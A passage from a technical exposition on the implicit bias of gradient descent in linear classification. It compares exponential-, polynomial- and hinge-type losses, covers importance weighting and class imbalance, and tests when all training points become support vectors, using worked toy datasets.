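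The losses differ most before the data are separated. Suppose 100 examples have margin 1 and one outlier has margin −5. The outlier supplies 80% of the total weight under the exponential loss and under 4% under the logistic loss. If the outlier is mislabeled, the wrong label largely determines the next steps under the exponential loss, whereas the other 100 examples outweigh it under the logistic loss. The exponential loss's large slope also makes gradient descent diverge at some large step sizes.

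This tolerance disappears in the limit if the features allow the mislabelled example to be separated along with the rest. Gradient descent on either loss then eventually fits the example, and both losses reach the same max-margin classifier. The losses still behave differently if training stops early, or if labels conflict, in which case they give different finite scores. Ji and colleagues note that their theory of limiting directions does not distinguish the two losses, even though the logistic loss and cross-entropy dominate in practice.

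### Which tails keep the max-margin limit

Rosset and co-authors gave a simple condition in their work on the regularisation path. For every ε between 0 and 1, the ratio

ℓ((1 − ε)m)/ℓ(m)

must tend to infinity as m grows. Giving up even 1% of a large margin then multiplies the loss by an arbitrarily large factor.

The earlier argument for the exponential loss then still applies. The max-margin vector of length B has a summed loss of at most nℓ(γB), which for any n falls below ℓ((1 − ε)γB) once B is large enough. The regularisation path therefore tends to the max-margin direction. If the loss is also convex and decreases strictly to zero, gradient descent tends to the same direction, because Ji and colleagues proved that the two paths then share a direction.

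Nacson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by analysing gradient descent itself. They require the slope to shrink faster than every inverse power of m and its tail to be somewhat regular, and they assume that the weights and gradients both converge in direction. Their result covers slopes that shrink like e^(−√m) and even m^(−log m), which shrinks much more slowly than an exponential.

The loss 1/m fails the condition, since the ratio is only 1/(1 − ε). Halving one example's margin doubles its loss, and lower losses on other examples can offset the increase. The slope of 1/m has size 1/m², so an example with twice the margin of another has a quarter of its weight in the gradient, however long training lasts. Under the exponential loss, its relative weight would tend to zero as the margins grow.

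With some decreasing losses, training does not converge to any direction. Ji and colleagues construct a convex, smooth, strictly decreasing loss that alternates between e^(−m) and 1/m over longer and longer ranges of m. On a suitable dataset, the direction of the regularisation path keeps oscillating, and their theorem implies that the direction of gradient descent does not converge either.

### Dataset A with a 1/m loss

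Take the loss 1/m for m ≥ 1 and continue it as the straight line 2 − m below that, which keeps it convex and its slope continuous. Suppose w settles in the direction (1,τ). The margins of z_1 = (1,0) and z_2 = (2,1) are then in the ratio 1 to 2 + τ, and their pulls in the ratio 1 to 1/(2 + τ)². Since w is in the long run a sum of these pulls, its direction must match theirs:

τ = 1/((2 + τ)² + 2), or τ³ + 4τ² + 6τ − 1 = 0.

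The root is τ ≈ 0.151, so the limit is 8.6° away from the max-margin direction (1,0). In the limit, the second example's pull is still 22% of the first's. The new input (−0.1,1) has a negative score under (1,0) and a positive score under (1,0.151), so the two directions predict different labels for it.

The heavier tail also makes the loss fall more slowly and the direction of the weights converge faster. Under gradient flow on the summed loss, the weights (4.30t)^(1/3) × (1,τ) are an exact solution once both margins exceed 1. At t = 10^6 the loss is 0.009, compared with 0.000001 for the exponential loss. The distance between two gradient flows on the same convex function never increases, so every other solution stays within a bounded distance of this exact solution, whose length grows like t^(1/3). The error in direction therefore falls at least as fast as t^(−1/3). From a start at zero,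 the error is below 0.2° at t = 10^6, when the direction under the exponential loss is still 1.9° from its own limit.

In A, the heavier tail reduces the smallest normalised margin only slightly, from 1 to 0.989. The reduction can be much larger when many examples point in the same direction. Take one signed example (1,0) and 1,000 copies of (0,1). The max-margin direction is (1,1), with a margin of 0.707. Under the 1/m loss, the copies together outweigh the single example until its margin is a tenth of theirs, so the smallest normalised margin is about 0.1. For a loss with tail m^(−b), Ji and colleagues construct datasets where the maximum margin is a constant but the limiting margin is of order n^(−1/(b+1)).

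### A description that covers all these tails

For a polynomial tail, the regularisation path leads to an explicit formula. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, show that gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the direction θ of length 1 that minimises

Σ_i 1/(z_i·θ)^k

among the directions that separate the data, when the loss has the tail 1/m^k. Scaling θ by B multiplies the whole sum by B^(−k), so the best direction is the same at every length. The starting point and the shape of the loss at small margins drop out. Minimising the sum on dataset A gives the cubic equation above.

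Ji and Telgarsky analyse losses with exponential and polynomial tails together, using a dual problem with one variable q_i per example. They replace the summed loss with a combined margin, the margin at which a single example would have that much loss. The variable q_i is the derivative of the combined margin with respect to example i's margin. It equals the slope of the loss at example i's margin divided by the slope at the combined margin, and this division keeps the q_i from all shrinking to zero. Under conditions on the loss and step size, the classifier's direction converges to that of Σ_i q_i z_i, where the q_i make this vector as short as possible within a set that depends on the loss.

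Lai and Muthukumar (2023), in *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions*, simplify that set with a function g that summarises the tail. Suppose an example accounts for a share s of the total loss. Then g(s) is its slope relative to that of a single example carrying the whole loss, in the limit of small loss. For the exponential loss, the slope equals the loss in size, so g(s) = s, and the logistic loss has the same g. For the tail 1/m^k, g(s) = s^((k+1)/k), which is s² for 1/m. The problem becomes

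minimise |Σ_i q_i z_i| subject to q_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i g^(−1)(q_i) ≥ 1.

At the solution, the last constraint holds with equality, so the shares of the loss add up to 1. With g(s) = s, the q_i are the shares, and the problem reduces to finding the shortest weighted average that underlies the normalised updates, which gives the max-margin direction. On dataset A with the 1/m loss, the shares are 0.683 and 0.317. Squaring them gives q = (0.466, 0.101), and q_1z_1 + q_2z_2 = (0.667, 0.101), which again has slope 0.151.

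### Why the choice of loss matters less in high dimensions

When the feature vectors are nearly orthogonal and of nearly equal length, all these losses lead to nearly the same classifier, the minimum-norm interpolator. At the solution of the dual problem, the margin of each example is proportional to the derivative of g^(−1) at q_i. Lai and Muthukumar assume that g is convex, so this derivative never increases with q_i. But for nearly orthogonal examples of equal length, the margin is also roughly proportional to q_i. Both relations can hold only if the q_i, and therefore the margins, are nearly equal.

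Their theorem uses the matrix XX^T of inner products between feature vectors. Suppose the feature vectors are linearly independent, and XX^T differs from some multiple aI of the identity by at most a/3 in spectral norm. Then the distance between the limiting direction and that of the interpolator, both scaled to length 1, is at most

C |XX^T y − a y|/(a|y|),

where C is a universal constant. For n examples with d independent standard Gaussian features, the bound is of order √(n/d) with high probability. The features may also have unequal variances, in which case effective dimensions replace d. A few dominant features can make these much smaller than the actual number of features, so a large d alone does not ensure agreement.

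Dataset A is far from this regime. The 1/m loss leads even further from its interpolator, (1,−1), than the exponential loss does.

Losses with heavier tails lead to exactly the interpolator's direction much less often than losses with exponential tails. When g is strictly convex, as it is for all polynomial tails, Lai and Muthukumar show that the limit has this direction if and only if y is an eigenvector of XX^T. In terms of the signed examples, this means that the sum z_1 + … + z_n must give every example the same margin. In dataset B the sum gives margins 1.5 and 1.75, so the condition fails. The 1/m loss leads to (1,0.591) on this dataset, although the max-margin classifier and the interpolator are both (1,0.5). The condition for exponential tails is weaker, and dataset B satisfies it. A later section examines that condition.

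Losses with polynomial and exponential tails can lead to different classifiers even when the feature vectors are exactly orthogonal, if their lengths differ. With the tail 1/m^k, each example's margin is then proportional to its squared length raised to the power 1/(k+2). For k = 1, an example twice as long as another gets a margin 1.59 times as large. With an exponential tail, the two margins are equal.

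### Weighting some examples more

Importance weighting multiplies the losses of chosen examples by a constant Q, usually because they are rarer in the training data than in the population of interest. With an exponential tail,

Q e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log Q)),

so the weight acts like a constant shift of the margin, by 2.3 for Q = 10. Margins grow like log t, and the shift becomes negligible beside them. For whole-number weights there is an even shorter argument, which Wang and colleagues give: weighting an example by 10 is the same as including it ten times, and copies do not change the max-margin classifier. They credit the theorem for general weights to Xu, Ye and Ruan.

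However, the effect of weighting vanishes very slowly. If z_2 in dataset A is given weight 10 and gradient flow starts from zero on the summed exponential loss, the classifier's second weight settles at (log 31)/3 ≈ 1.145 instead of 0.462. The classifier's angle to (1,0) is 9.3° at t = 10^3 and 4.7° at t = 10^6, compared with 3.8° and 1.9° without weighting. A theorem about the limit is therefore weak evidence that weighting has no effect in a run of ordinary length.

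With a polynomial tail the effect is permanent. For the tail 1/m^k and weight Q on the second example, the limiting slope solves

τ = Q/((2 + τ)^(k+1) + 2Q).

| Tail of the loss | Slope τ, equal weights | Slope τ, weight 10 on z_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | 0.191 | 0.421 |
| 1/m | 0.151 | 0.389 |
| 1/m² | 0.090 | 0.309 |
| 1/m⁵ | 0.015 | 0.096 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0 |

The weight Q on minority examples is usually set to R, the ratio of majority to minority examples, which makes the weighted training loss an unbiased estimate of the loss on balanced data. For the 1/m loss, Wang and colleagues instead prove a guarantee with a weight near R³. The cube arises because, when examples are nearly orthogonal and equal in length, a minority example's q_i is proportional to both its margin m_i and Q/m_i², and therefore to Q^(1/3). Since q_i is only Q^(1/3) times as large for a minority example as for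 a majority one, the two groups balance when Q = R³.

Their guarantee assumes two clusters of points with orthogonal centres and far more features than examples. On balanced test data, the weighted classifier's error is at most exp(−c n|μ|⁴/(R d)), where |μ| is the distance of each centre from the origin and c is a constant. The max-margin classifier's error is at least 1/8 once the imbalance is severe enough. When n, d, |μ| and R grow together at certain rates, the weighted classifier's error tends to zero while the max-margin error stays above 1/8.

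Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks, which their theorem does not cover, past perfect training accuracy. One task was to tell cats from dogs with ten times as many cats in the training set. Weighting improved results with the polynomial-tailed loss, and raising the weights to a power above 1 improved them further. With cross-entropy, weighting had little effect unless training was stopped early, in which case it also helped.

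To study the early phase of training directly, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the network distinguished the two common classes from each other by step 40, common classes from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare classes from each other only at step 183. With weighting, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70.

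They explain the order of learning with a two-layer linear model trained with the squared loss. The time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a singular value of the label matrix, and the singular value for telling common classes apart is √R times the one for rare classes. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the two learning times equal. The weighted and unweighted versions end at the same scores, so weighting helps only by changing when the network learns the rare classes. Because the model uses the squared loss, it explains the cross-entropy experiment only by analogy, though the order of learning is the same in both.

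Weights also have a lasting effect where the loss has a finite minimiser. In dataset C, a weight Q on the negative copy of (0,1) changes the limiting score there from log 3 to log(3/Q), so Q = 3 lowers the predicted probability from 3/4 to 1/2. Weighting therefore remains useful when examples outnumber features and the classes overlap. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose the weights in the underparameterized case, when only the last layer of a network is retrained.

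### Losses designed for rare classes

Adding a class-dependent constant to the scores inside the loss does not change the limit, for the same reason that weighting does not: the constant becomes negligible as the scores grow. Multiplying the margin can change the limit. If the loss on an example uses m/δ in place of m, the max-margin constraint for that example becomes m ≥ δ. In dataset A, z_2 already has margin 2, so any δ up to 2 on that example leaves the limit unchanged, while δ = 2.2 moves it to (1,0.2).

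Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, compared several such methods on Gaussian clusters with orthogonal centres, in the limit of many features and a fixed training set. They call the use of one δ per class margin adjustment. Their formulas give these errors on the worse of two classes, when both have signal strength 1 in their units and the classifier has no offset:

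| Rare and common training examples | Max-margin | Best margin adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 10 and 100 | 17% | 0.13% |
| 10 and 1,000 | 38% | 0.08% |

Adding common examples makes the max-margin classifier worse on the rare class. In this regime w is roughly the sum of all the signed examples, so the random variation in 1,000 common examples outweighs the signal from 10 rare ones. Discarding 990 of the common examples would reduce the error from 38% to 1.3%, but margin adjustment does far better because it keeps them. When the signal strengths are equal, the best δ is inversely proportional to class size.

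A learned offset makes the unadjusted classifier even worse. With unequal class sizes, its error on the worst class approaches 100% as the number of features grows. Logit adjustment fixes this by shifting the offsets after training with ordinary cross-entropy. Mor and Carmon prove that logit adjustment is at least as good as margin adjustment when all classes have equal signal strength, but margin adjustment can do better when the rare classes have the stronger signal.

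Mor and Carmon are more critical of class-dependent temperature, which divides each class's score by its own constant. With two classes, it has no effect on the limit. With three or more, it can leave training examples misclassified even on separable data, and in some instances it does almost no better than chance on the worst class while margin adjustment has almost no error. Not all of these failures carried over to neural networks. When they fine-tuned an image model, class-dependent temperature performed about as well as margin adjustment, though it was more sensitive to tuning.

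### More than two classes

With K classes, the classifier has one weight vector w_k per class and predicts the class with the highest score w_k·x. Soudry and colleagues extend their theorem to cross-entropy in this setting. On separable data, gradient descent converges in direction to the solution of

minimise Σ_k |w_k|² subject to (w_(y_i) − w_k)·x_i ≥ 1 for every example i and every wrong class k,

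where y_i is now the number of the correct class. With two classes, the solution has w_1 = −w_2, and the difference w_1 − w_2 is the binary max-margin classifier.

Lai and Muthukumar extend the approximation theorem to a family of multi-class losses that apply a single decreasing function to a combination of all K scores. With these losses, each class's weight vector points in nearly the same direction as its own minimum-norm interpolator in high dimensions. For cross-entropy, which is outside this family, they derive a condition for exact agreement with the interpolator whose target scores are (K − 1)/K for the correct class and −1/K for each of the others.

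## How does the hinge loss differ?

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is zero on every example whose margin m is at least 1. On separable data it therefore has finite minimisers, namely all the w with w·z_i ≥ 1 for every i. The hard-margin SVM solution is the shortest of these. Gradient descent on the hinge loss alone stops at the first one it reaches, which need not be the shortest and depends on the data, the starting point and the step size.

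The theorems of Soudry et al. and Ji et al. do not apply to the hinge loss, because they require a loss that never stops decreasing. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that requiring a margin has no effect unless one also penalises large weight vectors. Any separating direction satisfies the margin constraints once the weight vector w is long enough, so a hinge loss of zero does not rule out any of them.

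### Where training stops on datasets A and B

Every signed example with a margin below 1 contributes to the gradient with full weight, and the others contribute nothing. The slope is undefined at a margin of exactly 1, and taking it to be zero there gives a subgradient method. Under gradient flow on the summed hinge loss, w therefore moves in straight lines and can change direction only when some margin reaches 1.

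On dataset A, with z_1 = (1,0) and z_2 = (2,1), gradient flow on the hinge loss starts at zero with velocity (3,1). The margins of z_1 and z_2 grow at rates 3 and 7, so z_2 reaches margin 1 first, at t = 1/7, when w = (3/7, 1/7). After that, only z_1 contributes to the gradient, and w moves along (1,0) until it stops at (1, 1/7). This solution gives the new input (−0.1, 1) a positive score, while the max-margin classifier, (1,0), gives it a negative score.

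On dataset B, with z_1 = (1,0) and z_2 = (0.5,1), the flow starts with velocity (1.5,1). The second margin reaches 1 at w = (6/7, 4/7), and the flow then continues to (1, 4/7), where it stops. The max-margin classifier is instead (1, 0.5).

| Dataset and start | Method | Stops at | Angle to max-margin | Smallest normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, (0, 0) | Flow | (1, 0.143) | 8.1° | 0.990 |
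| A, (0, 0) | Steps of size 1 | (3, 1) | 18.4° | 0.949 |
| A, (0, 5) | Flow | (1, 5) | 78.7° | 0.196 |
| A, (1, −1) | Either | (1, −1) | 45° | 0.707 |
| B, (0, 0) | Flow | (1, 0.571) | 3.2° | 0.868 |
| B, (0, 0) | Steps of size 1 | (1.5, 1) | 7.1° | 0.832 |

The best possible values in the last column are 1 for A and 0.894 for B. The starting point (1,−1) is the minimum-norm interpolator of dataset A. Both its margins are already 1, so hinge training does not move it, while logistic training would slowly turn it towards (1,0).

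When training starts at zero, w is always a combination Σ c_i z_i, where c_i measures how long example i has contributed to the gradient. These weights are non-negative, as the SVM's optimality conditions require, but they violate the condition that every example with a margin above 1 has weight zero. In dataset A, the weights are 5/7 and 1/7, although the second example's margin ends at 15/7. The logistic loss leaves a similar early contribution in w, but that contribution becomes negligible as w keeps growing, whereas hinge training stops before this happens.

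The flow from zero does end at the max-margin classifier if no two signed examples have a positive inner product. In that case, no example can raise another's margin above 1, so all margins end at exactly 1 and the optimality conditions hold. In dataset B the inner product is 0.5, so z_1 continues to raise the second margin, to 15/14, after z_2 has stopped contributing to the gradient.

Muthukumar and colleagues write that when every training point is a support vector, gradient descent gives the same result with the hinge, logistic and squared losses. Both examples in dataset B are support vectors. Training with the logistic or squared loss leads to the direction (1, 0.5), but plain hinge training from zero does not. The claim is right if "minimising the hinge loss" means solving the hard-margin SVM, which is how their abstract uses the phrase.

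Smoothing the hinge loss's corner does not in general make gradient descent favour the max-margin direction. Bao, Sakaue and Takezawa (2025), in *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses*, study losses with a "separation margin", a value beyond which the loss is exactly zero. Under such losses w stays bounded, and for two smooth examples they prove that gradient descent with any constant step size brings the loss below ε in order ε^(−1/2) and ε^(−1/3) steps, against 1/ε in the classical analysis. They leave the question of direction open, but Dataset A is a counterexample. The gradient from z_2 raises the second weight in the first step from zero, and no later step lowers it. Since w stays bounded, its final direction cannot be the max-margin direction (1,0).

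Gradient flow on the hinge loss, started from zero, still reaches at least half the maximum normalised margin. Example i contributes to the gradient only while w·z_i is below 1. The max-margin classifier ŵ has ŵ·z_i of at least 1, so moving w along z_i brings it closer to ŵ. The distance from w to ŵ starts at |ŵ| and never grows, so w is never longer than 2|ŵ|. When the flow stops, every w·z_i is at least 1, so the smallest normalised margin is at least 1/(2|ŵ|), which is half the maximum. This guarantee does not extend to other starting points, as the start at (0,5) shows.

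### The perceptron

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s, goes through the examples one at a time and adds z_i to w whenever w·z_i ≤ 0. It stops when every margin is positive, however small. Rachkovskij, Osipov and colleagues (2026) show in *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* that, for the multi-class version, these updates are subgradient steps of size 1 on the loss max(0, −m), the hinge loss with its corner at 0 instead of 1. They also point out that this loss is zero at w = 0, so a program that starts there and updates only when the loss is positive never changes w. Counting a tie as a mistake avoids the problem.

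The classifier a perceptron learns can depend on the order of the examples. On dataset A, a perceptron that processes z_1 first moves to (1,0), which happens to be the max-margin classifier, and stops. If it processes z_2 first, it stops at (2,1), 27° away.

Hinge-loss training and the perceptron are the same procedure with different margin thresholds. When training starts from zero with step size η, the weights are w = ηv, where v is a sum of signed examples z_i. Hinge training updates on an example when w·z_i < 1, which is equivalent to v·z_i < 1/η. It is therefore a perceptron with a required margin of 1/η, which approaches zero as η grows.

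The classical perceptron argument then shows what the step size controls. Suppose that no signed example is longer than 1 and that training uses one example at a time. Each update raises the component of w in the max-margin direction by at least ηγ, where γ is the maximum margin. It raises |w|² by at most 2η + η², because w·z_i was below 1. After k updates,

ηγk ≤ |w| ≤ √((2η + η²)k).

Hence k is at most (2/η + 1)/γ², and the final smallest normalised margin is at least γ/(2 + η). Small steps give nearly the half-margin guarantee of gradient flow but require more updates. As η grows, the bound on k approaches the perceptron's 1/γ² and the guarantee on the margin vanishes. Collobert and Bengio (2004), in *Links between Perceptrons, MLPs and SVMs*, likewise found that the learning rate or early stopping can still control the margin after the margin-maximisation term is removed from the SVM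 objective.

Rachkovskij and colleagues propose a different remedy. They require the correct class's score to exceed its competitors' by a fixed fraction of that score instead of a fixed amount, so scaling up all the weights does not help meet the requirement. In their experiments, this typically beat the standard perceptron and the SVM and ridge-regression baselines.

Logistic regression also resembles the perceptron when its steps are very large. Tyurin (2024), in *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm*, proved that for almost all separable datasets, as the step size η grows, w/η approaches the path of a batch perceptron, which adds all the misclassified examples at each step. This happens because a large η makes the margins large in magnitude, so the slope of the logistic loss is close to −1 on misclassified examples and close to 0 on the others. On 5,000 images from two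 classes in each of four datasets, runs with large steps matched the batch perceptron almost exactly.

In this regime the loss is a poor measure of progress. Tyurin considers the signed examples (1,−1) and (1,4). The first step from zero gives η(0.5, 0.75), where the first example has margin −η/4, so the loss grows with η. The next step gives about η(1, 0.25), which classifies both examples correctly. *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) extends the comparison to several classes and to finite step sizes. It shows that if η is large enough, gradient descent stays close to the perceptron's path until the perceptron stops. After that the logistic loss still has a nonzero gradient, so gradient descent keeps turning w towards the max-margin direction.

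### A small penalty makes the hinge solution exact

Adding a penalty on length gives the objective of the usual soft-margin SVM:

minimise (λ/2)|w|² + Σ_i max(0, 1 − w·z_i).

At the minimum, λw = Σ_i β_i z_i, where β_i is 1 for margins below 1, 0 for margins above 1, and anything in between at a margin of exactly 1. Now take the max-margin classifier ŵ = Σ_i α_i z_i and set β_i = λα_i. All the conditions hold provided that no λα_i exceeds 1. So the penalised solution is exactly ŵ whenever

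λ ≤ 1/max α_i.

This threshold is 1 for dataset A, where α = (1,0), and 4/3 for dataset B, where α = (0.75, 0.5). Lin (2001), in *Formulations of Support Vector Machines*, proved the threshold for SVMs with an unpenalised offset and showed that the solution always differs from ŵ above it. If several sets of weights α describe the same ŵ, the set whose largest weight is smallest determines the threshold.

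The logistic loss has no such threshold in general, because its slope is never zero and z_2 always contributes something. The following solutions for dataset A use the summed losses:

| λ | Hinge solution | Angle to (1,0) | Logistic solution | Angle to (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0.45, 0.10) | 13° | (0.28, 0.09) | 17° |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0° | (0.69, 0.18) | 14° |
| 0.1 | (1, 0) | 0° | (1.82, 0.21) | 6.6° |
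| 0.01 | (1, 0) | 0° | (3.41, 0.10) | 1.7° |

On dataset A, the hinge solution at λ = 2 is (0.5, 0), which already has the right direction. Lin notes that this can happen above the threshold but warns against relying on it. With input 0 in one class and inputs 1 and 100 in the other, the SVM's boundary is at 0.5 for λ up to 1/2. As λ increases further, the boundary eventually starts to move towards 100.

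Recovering ŵ exactly depends on the hinge loss's corner at m = 1. The squared hinge, max(0, 1 − m)², has slope zero there, so an example contributes to the loss gradient only if its margin is below 1. With the squared hinge, penalised solutions therefore only approach ŵ as λ falls. In Lin's example, the exact boundary is the line x_1 + x_2 = 0.5, while the squared hinge gives x_1 + x_2 = 0.5 − λ/2, where λ is the reciprocal of Lin's parameter C.

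### Does logistic regression become hinge-loss training?

As c grows, the rescaled logistic loss (1/c) log(1 + e^(−cm)) tends to the hinge-shaped function max(0, −m). Tyurin remarks that this limit is the perceptron loss, which has its corner at zero and does not require a positive margin. The common claim that logistic regression "becomes" an SVM, or hinge-loss training, on separable data is therefore wrong as a statement about the losses.

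Logistic regression and the SVM share a direction, but the hinge loss leads to it only when combined with a preference for short w. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved the penalized version of this result in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*. Their tail condition from the previous section has a counterpart for losses that reach zero at a finite margin, as the hinge loss does at 1. As λ falls to zero, the hinge solutions therefore tend to the same direction as the logistic and exponential ones, but stay finite.

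The two losses differ when λ is exactly zero. Gradient descent on the logistic loss still converges to the max-margin direction, as shown earlier, but on the hinge loss it can stop at any separating direction, depending on where it starts.

### Shrinking the penalty during training

The threshold 1/max α_i is usually unknown before training, because computing it requires the solution. Molitor, Needell and Ward (2019), in *Bias of Homotopic Gradient Descent for the Hinge Loss*, avoid the problem by lowering λ in stages. Each stage runs a number of subgradient steps on the penalised average hinge loss,

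w ← (1 − λη)w + (η/n) Σ z_i, summed over the examples with margin at most 1,

and then averages the iterates. That average is the starting point for the next stage, which has a smaller λ, a smaller η and more steps. In the recommended setting, stage s has λ = 1/√(s_0 + s) and (s_0 + s)² steps, where s_0 is a constant such as 10.

The error has two parts, the distance from the average to the current penalised solution and the distance from that solution to ŵ. A large λ reduces the first, while a small λ reduces the second. Molitor and colleagues balance the two and prove that after k steps in total, the distance to ŵ is at most of order k^(−1/6+δ), where increasing s_0 can make δ > 0 arbitrarily small. The margin shortfall shrinks at the same rate, and 1 minus the cosine shrinks like k^(−1/3+2δ). If they had known the threshold, a fixed penalty would have given a rate of k^(−1/4), or k^(−1/2)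 with weighted steps.

These rates are eventually faster than the 1/log k of logistic regression with fixed steps, but if one ignores the constants, k^(−1/6) is smaller than 1/log k only after about 24 million steps. The schedule also lowers λ slowly. With s_0 = 10, λ takes about 328,000 steps to fall to 0.1 and about 3 × 10^11 to fall to 0.01. For the average loss, the penalised solution is exact only once λ falls to 1/(n max α_i). This threshold is at most γ², because the α_i add up to 1/γ², so a dataset with a maximum margin γ of 0.1 needs a λ of 0.01 or less.

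The staged method's experimental results look better than its theoretical ones. On a two-dimensional synthetic dataset with four support vectors at ±(0.5, 1.5) and ±(1.5, 0.5) and ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), it approached the max-margin direction much faster than logistic regression with a fixed step size. When Molitor and colleagues multiplied the second feature by 20, logistic regression slowed considerably, while the staged method hardly slowed at all. They describe the advantage as unsurprising because their method uses an explicit penalty. They did not test the faster normalised versions of logistic regression.

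### Raising the target instead

*Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss* (Lizama, 2020) uses no penalty. Its "complete hinge loss" replaces the 1 in the hinge loss with a target β, which starts at zero. As usual, training adds to w the examples whose margins are at or below β. Whenever all margins have reached the target, β rises by a fixed amount and training resumes.

On dataset A with increments of 1, gradient flow first goes to (1, 1/7), as before. When the target rises to 2, the second margin is already 15/7, so only z_1 contributes to the gradient and w moves to (2, 1/7), then to (3, 1/7), and so on. The early contribution of z_2 to w stays the same size while w grows. On dataset B, both examples keep contributing to the gradient. At target k the weights are (k, k/2 + e), where e rises from 1/14 towards 1/8, so the angle to the max-margin direction falls from 3.2° at the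 first target to 0.6° at the tenth and 0.06° at the hundredth. The flow reaches the hundredth target at about t = 75. Under the exponential loss, the angle is still 2.5° at t = 1,000.

This procedure implicitly favors a short w. If we divide w by the current target, the required margin is always 1, and raising the target from k to k + 1 multiplies the rescaled weights by k/(k + 1). Each increase shrinks the rescaled weights a little, and training on the hinge loss then brings the margins back up to 1.

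Lizama proves that after t steps the smallest normalised margin is within order n/t of the maximum, assuming that the support vectors span the space and that the increment exceeds γη. The proof shows that w stays within a fixed distance of a multiple of ŵ, while the target rises at least once every order n steps. The theorem bounds the distance between the directions of w and ŵ by order √(n/t), but dividing the fixed distance by the length of w, which grows in proportion to t/n, gives order n/t. The distance between the directions also shrinks at this rate in datasets A and B. The margin rate has the same dependence on t as the 1/t rate that *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) lists for normalised gradient descent.

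Lizama also trained neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, and reported these test errors:

| Task | Complete hinge | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, normalised gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.39% | 1.80% | 1.50% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | 8.86% | 9.16% | 9.86% |

Each figure is the lowest test error reached during training, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would if the stopping point had been chosen without the test set. Out of 10,000 test images, the complete hinge loss misclassifies 11 fewer than the better cross-entropy run on MNIST and 30 fewer on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 runs used a small length penalty for every method, and the target rose once the hinge loss fell to 4 rather than zero. The results suggest that the complete hinge loss is a workable way to train a network, but the differences are too small to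 credit to larger margins.

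## When do all training points end up with the same margin?

The max-margin classifier gives every training point the same margin when the feature vectors are close enough to orthogonal, which usually requires many more features than examples. Every point is then a support vector, a phenomenon called support vector proliferation, and the max-margin classifier is also the minimum-norm interpolator. Label smoothing, a common change to the training labels, also equalises the margins, but it requires only that the feature vectors be linearly independent.

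### How many points lie beyond the margin line

With few features, almost all points lie beyond the margin line. Hsu and colleagues quote an estimate by Buhot and Gordon for independent Gaussian features with equal variance. If the data are separable and the number of examples n is much larger than the number of features d, about 0.952d examples are support vectors. With 10 features and 1,000 examples, that is nine or ten support vectors.

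When n and d are both large and the labels are random, *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions* (2022) gives the whole distribution of the normalised margins. They follow the distribution of max(κ, Z), where Z is a standard normal variable and κ is the smallest normalised margin. The share of examples on the margin line is therefore Φ(κ), the probability that Z is below κ. (The paper's text swaps this share with its complement.) The value of κ solves E[max(κ + Z, 0)^2] = d/n, a formula that goes back to the physicist Elizabeth Gardner. Together these give:

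| Features per example, d/n | Share that are support vectors | Expected number beyond the margin line out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 319 |
| 2 | 85% | 150 |
| 5 | 97.7% | 23 |
| 10 | 99.87% | 1.3 |
| 15 | 99.99% | 0.09 |

No fixed ratio d/n is enough to give all training points the same margin for every n. With ten features per example, about one point in a dataset of 1,000 has a larger margin than the rest, and in a dataset of a million, more than a thousand do.

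### The exact test

If the feature vectors are linearly independent, the minimum-norm interpolator is w = X^T β with β = (XX^T)^(−1)y. Since x_i = y_i z_i, the weight on the signed example z_i is α_i = y_i β_i. All the margins equal 1, so the only SVM optimality condition that can fail is α_i ≥ 0. If every α_i is non-negative, the interpolator is the max-margin classifier.

The converse also holds. If the max-margin classifier gives every example a margin of 1, it is both an interpolator and a combination of the signed examples. Only one vector has both properties, and because the examples are linearly independent, its weights are unique and must be the α_i. SVM weights are non-negative, so every α_i is non-negative.

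Hsu and colleagues state that every training example is a support vector exactly when each entry of (XX^T)^(−1)y has the same sign as the corresponding label. An entry of exactly zero, which occurs only in degenerate data, still leaves the two classifiers equal. Lai and Muthukumar derived the same condition for exponential-tailed losses without using the SVM.

If both examples in dataset A have the label +1, their feature vectors are (1,0) and (2,1). Then XX^T has rows (1,2) and (2,5), and its inverse has rows (5,−2) and (−2,1). Multiplying the inverse by y = (1,1) gives (3,−1). The second entry is negative although its label is +1, so A fails the test. For dataset B, the inverse has rows (1.25,−0.5) and (−0.5,1), and the product is (0.75,0.5), so B passes.

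The outcome depends on the labels as well as the features. If the second example in A keeps its features but has the label −1, the product is (7,−3). Both signs match the labels, so both examples are support vectors.

Hsu and colleagues also give a leave-one-out form of the test, which has a short proof. Let w_(−i) be the minimum-norm interpolator of all the examples except i, and let r be the part of z_i that is orthogonal to the others. Adding a multiple of r to w_(−i) leaves the other margins at 1. It brings the margin of example i to 1 when the multiple is

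(1 − w_(−i)·z_i)/|r|^2.

This multiple is the weight α_i, so α_i is positive exactly when w_(−i)·z_i < 1. For all the weights to be positive, every example must have a margin below 1 under the interpolator of the others. In A, interpolating z_1 alone gives (1,0), under which z_2 has a margin of 2, so the weight on z_2 is negative.

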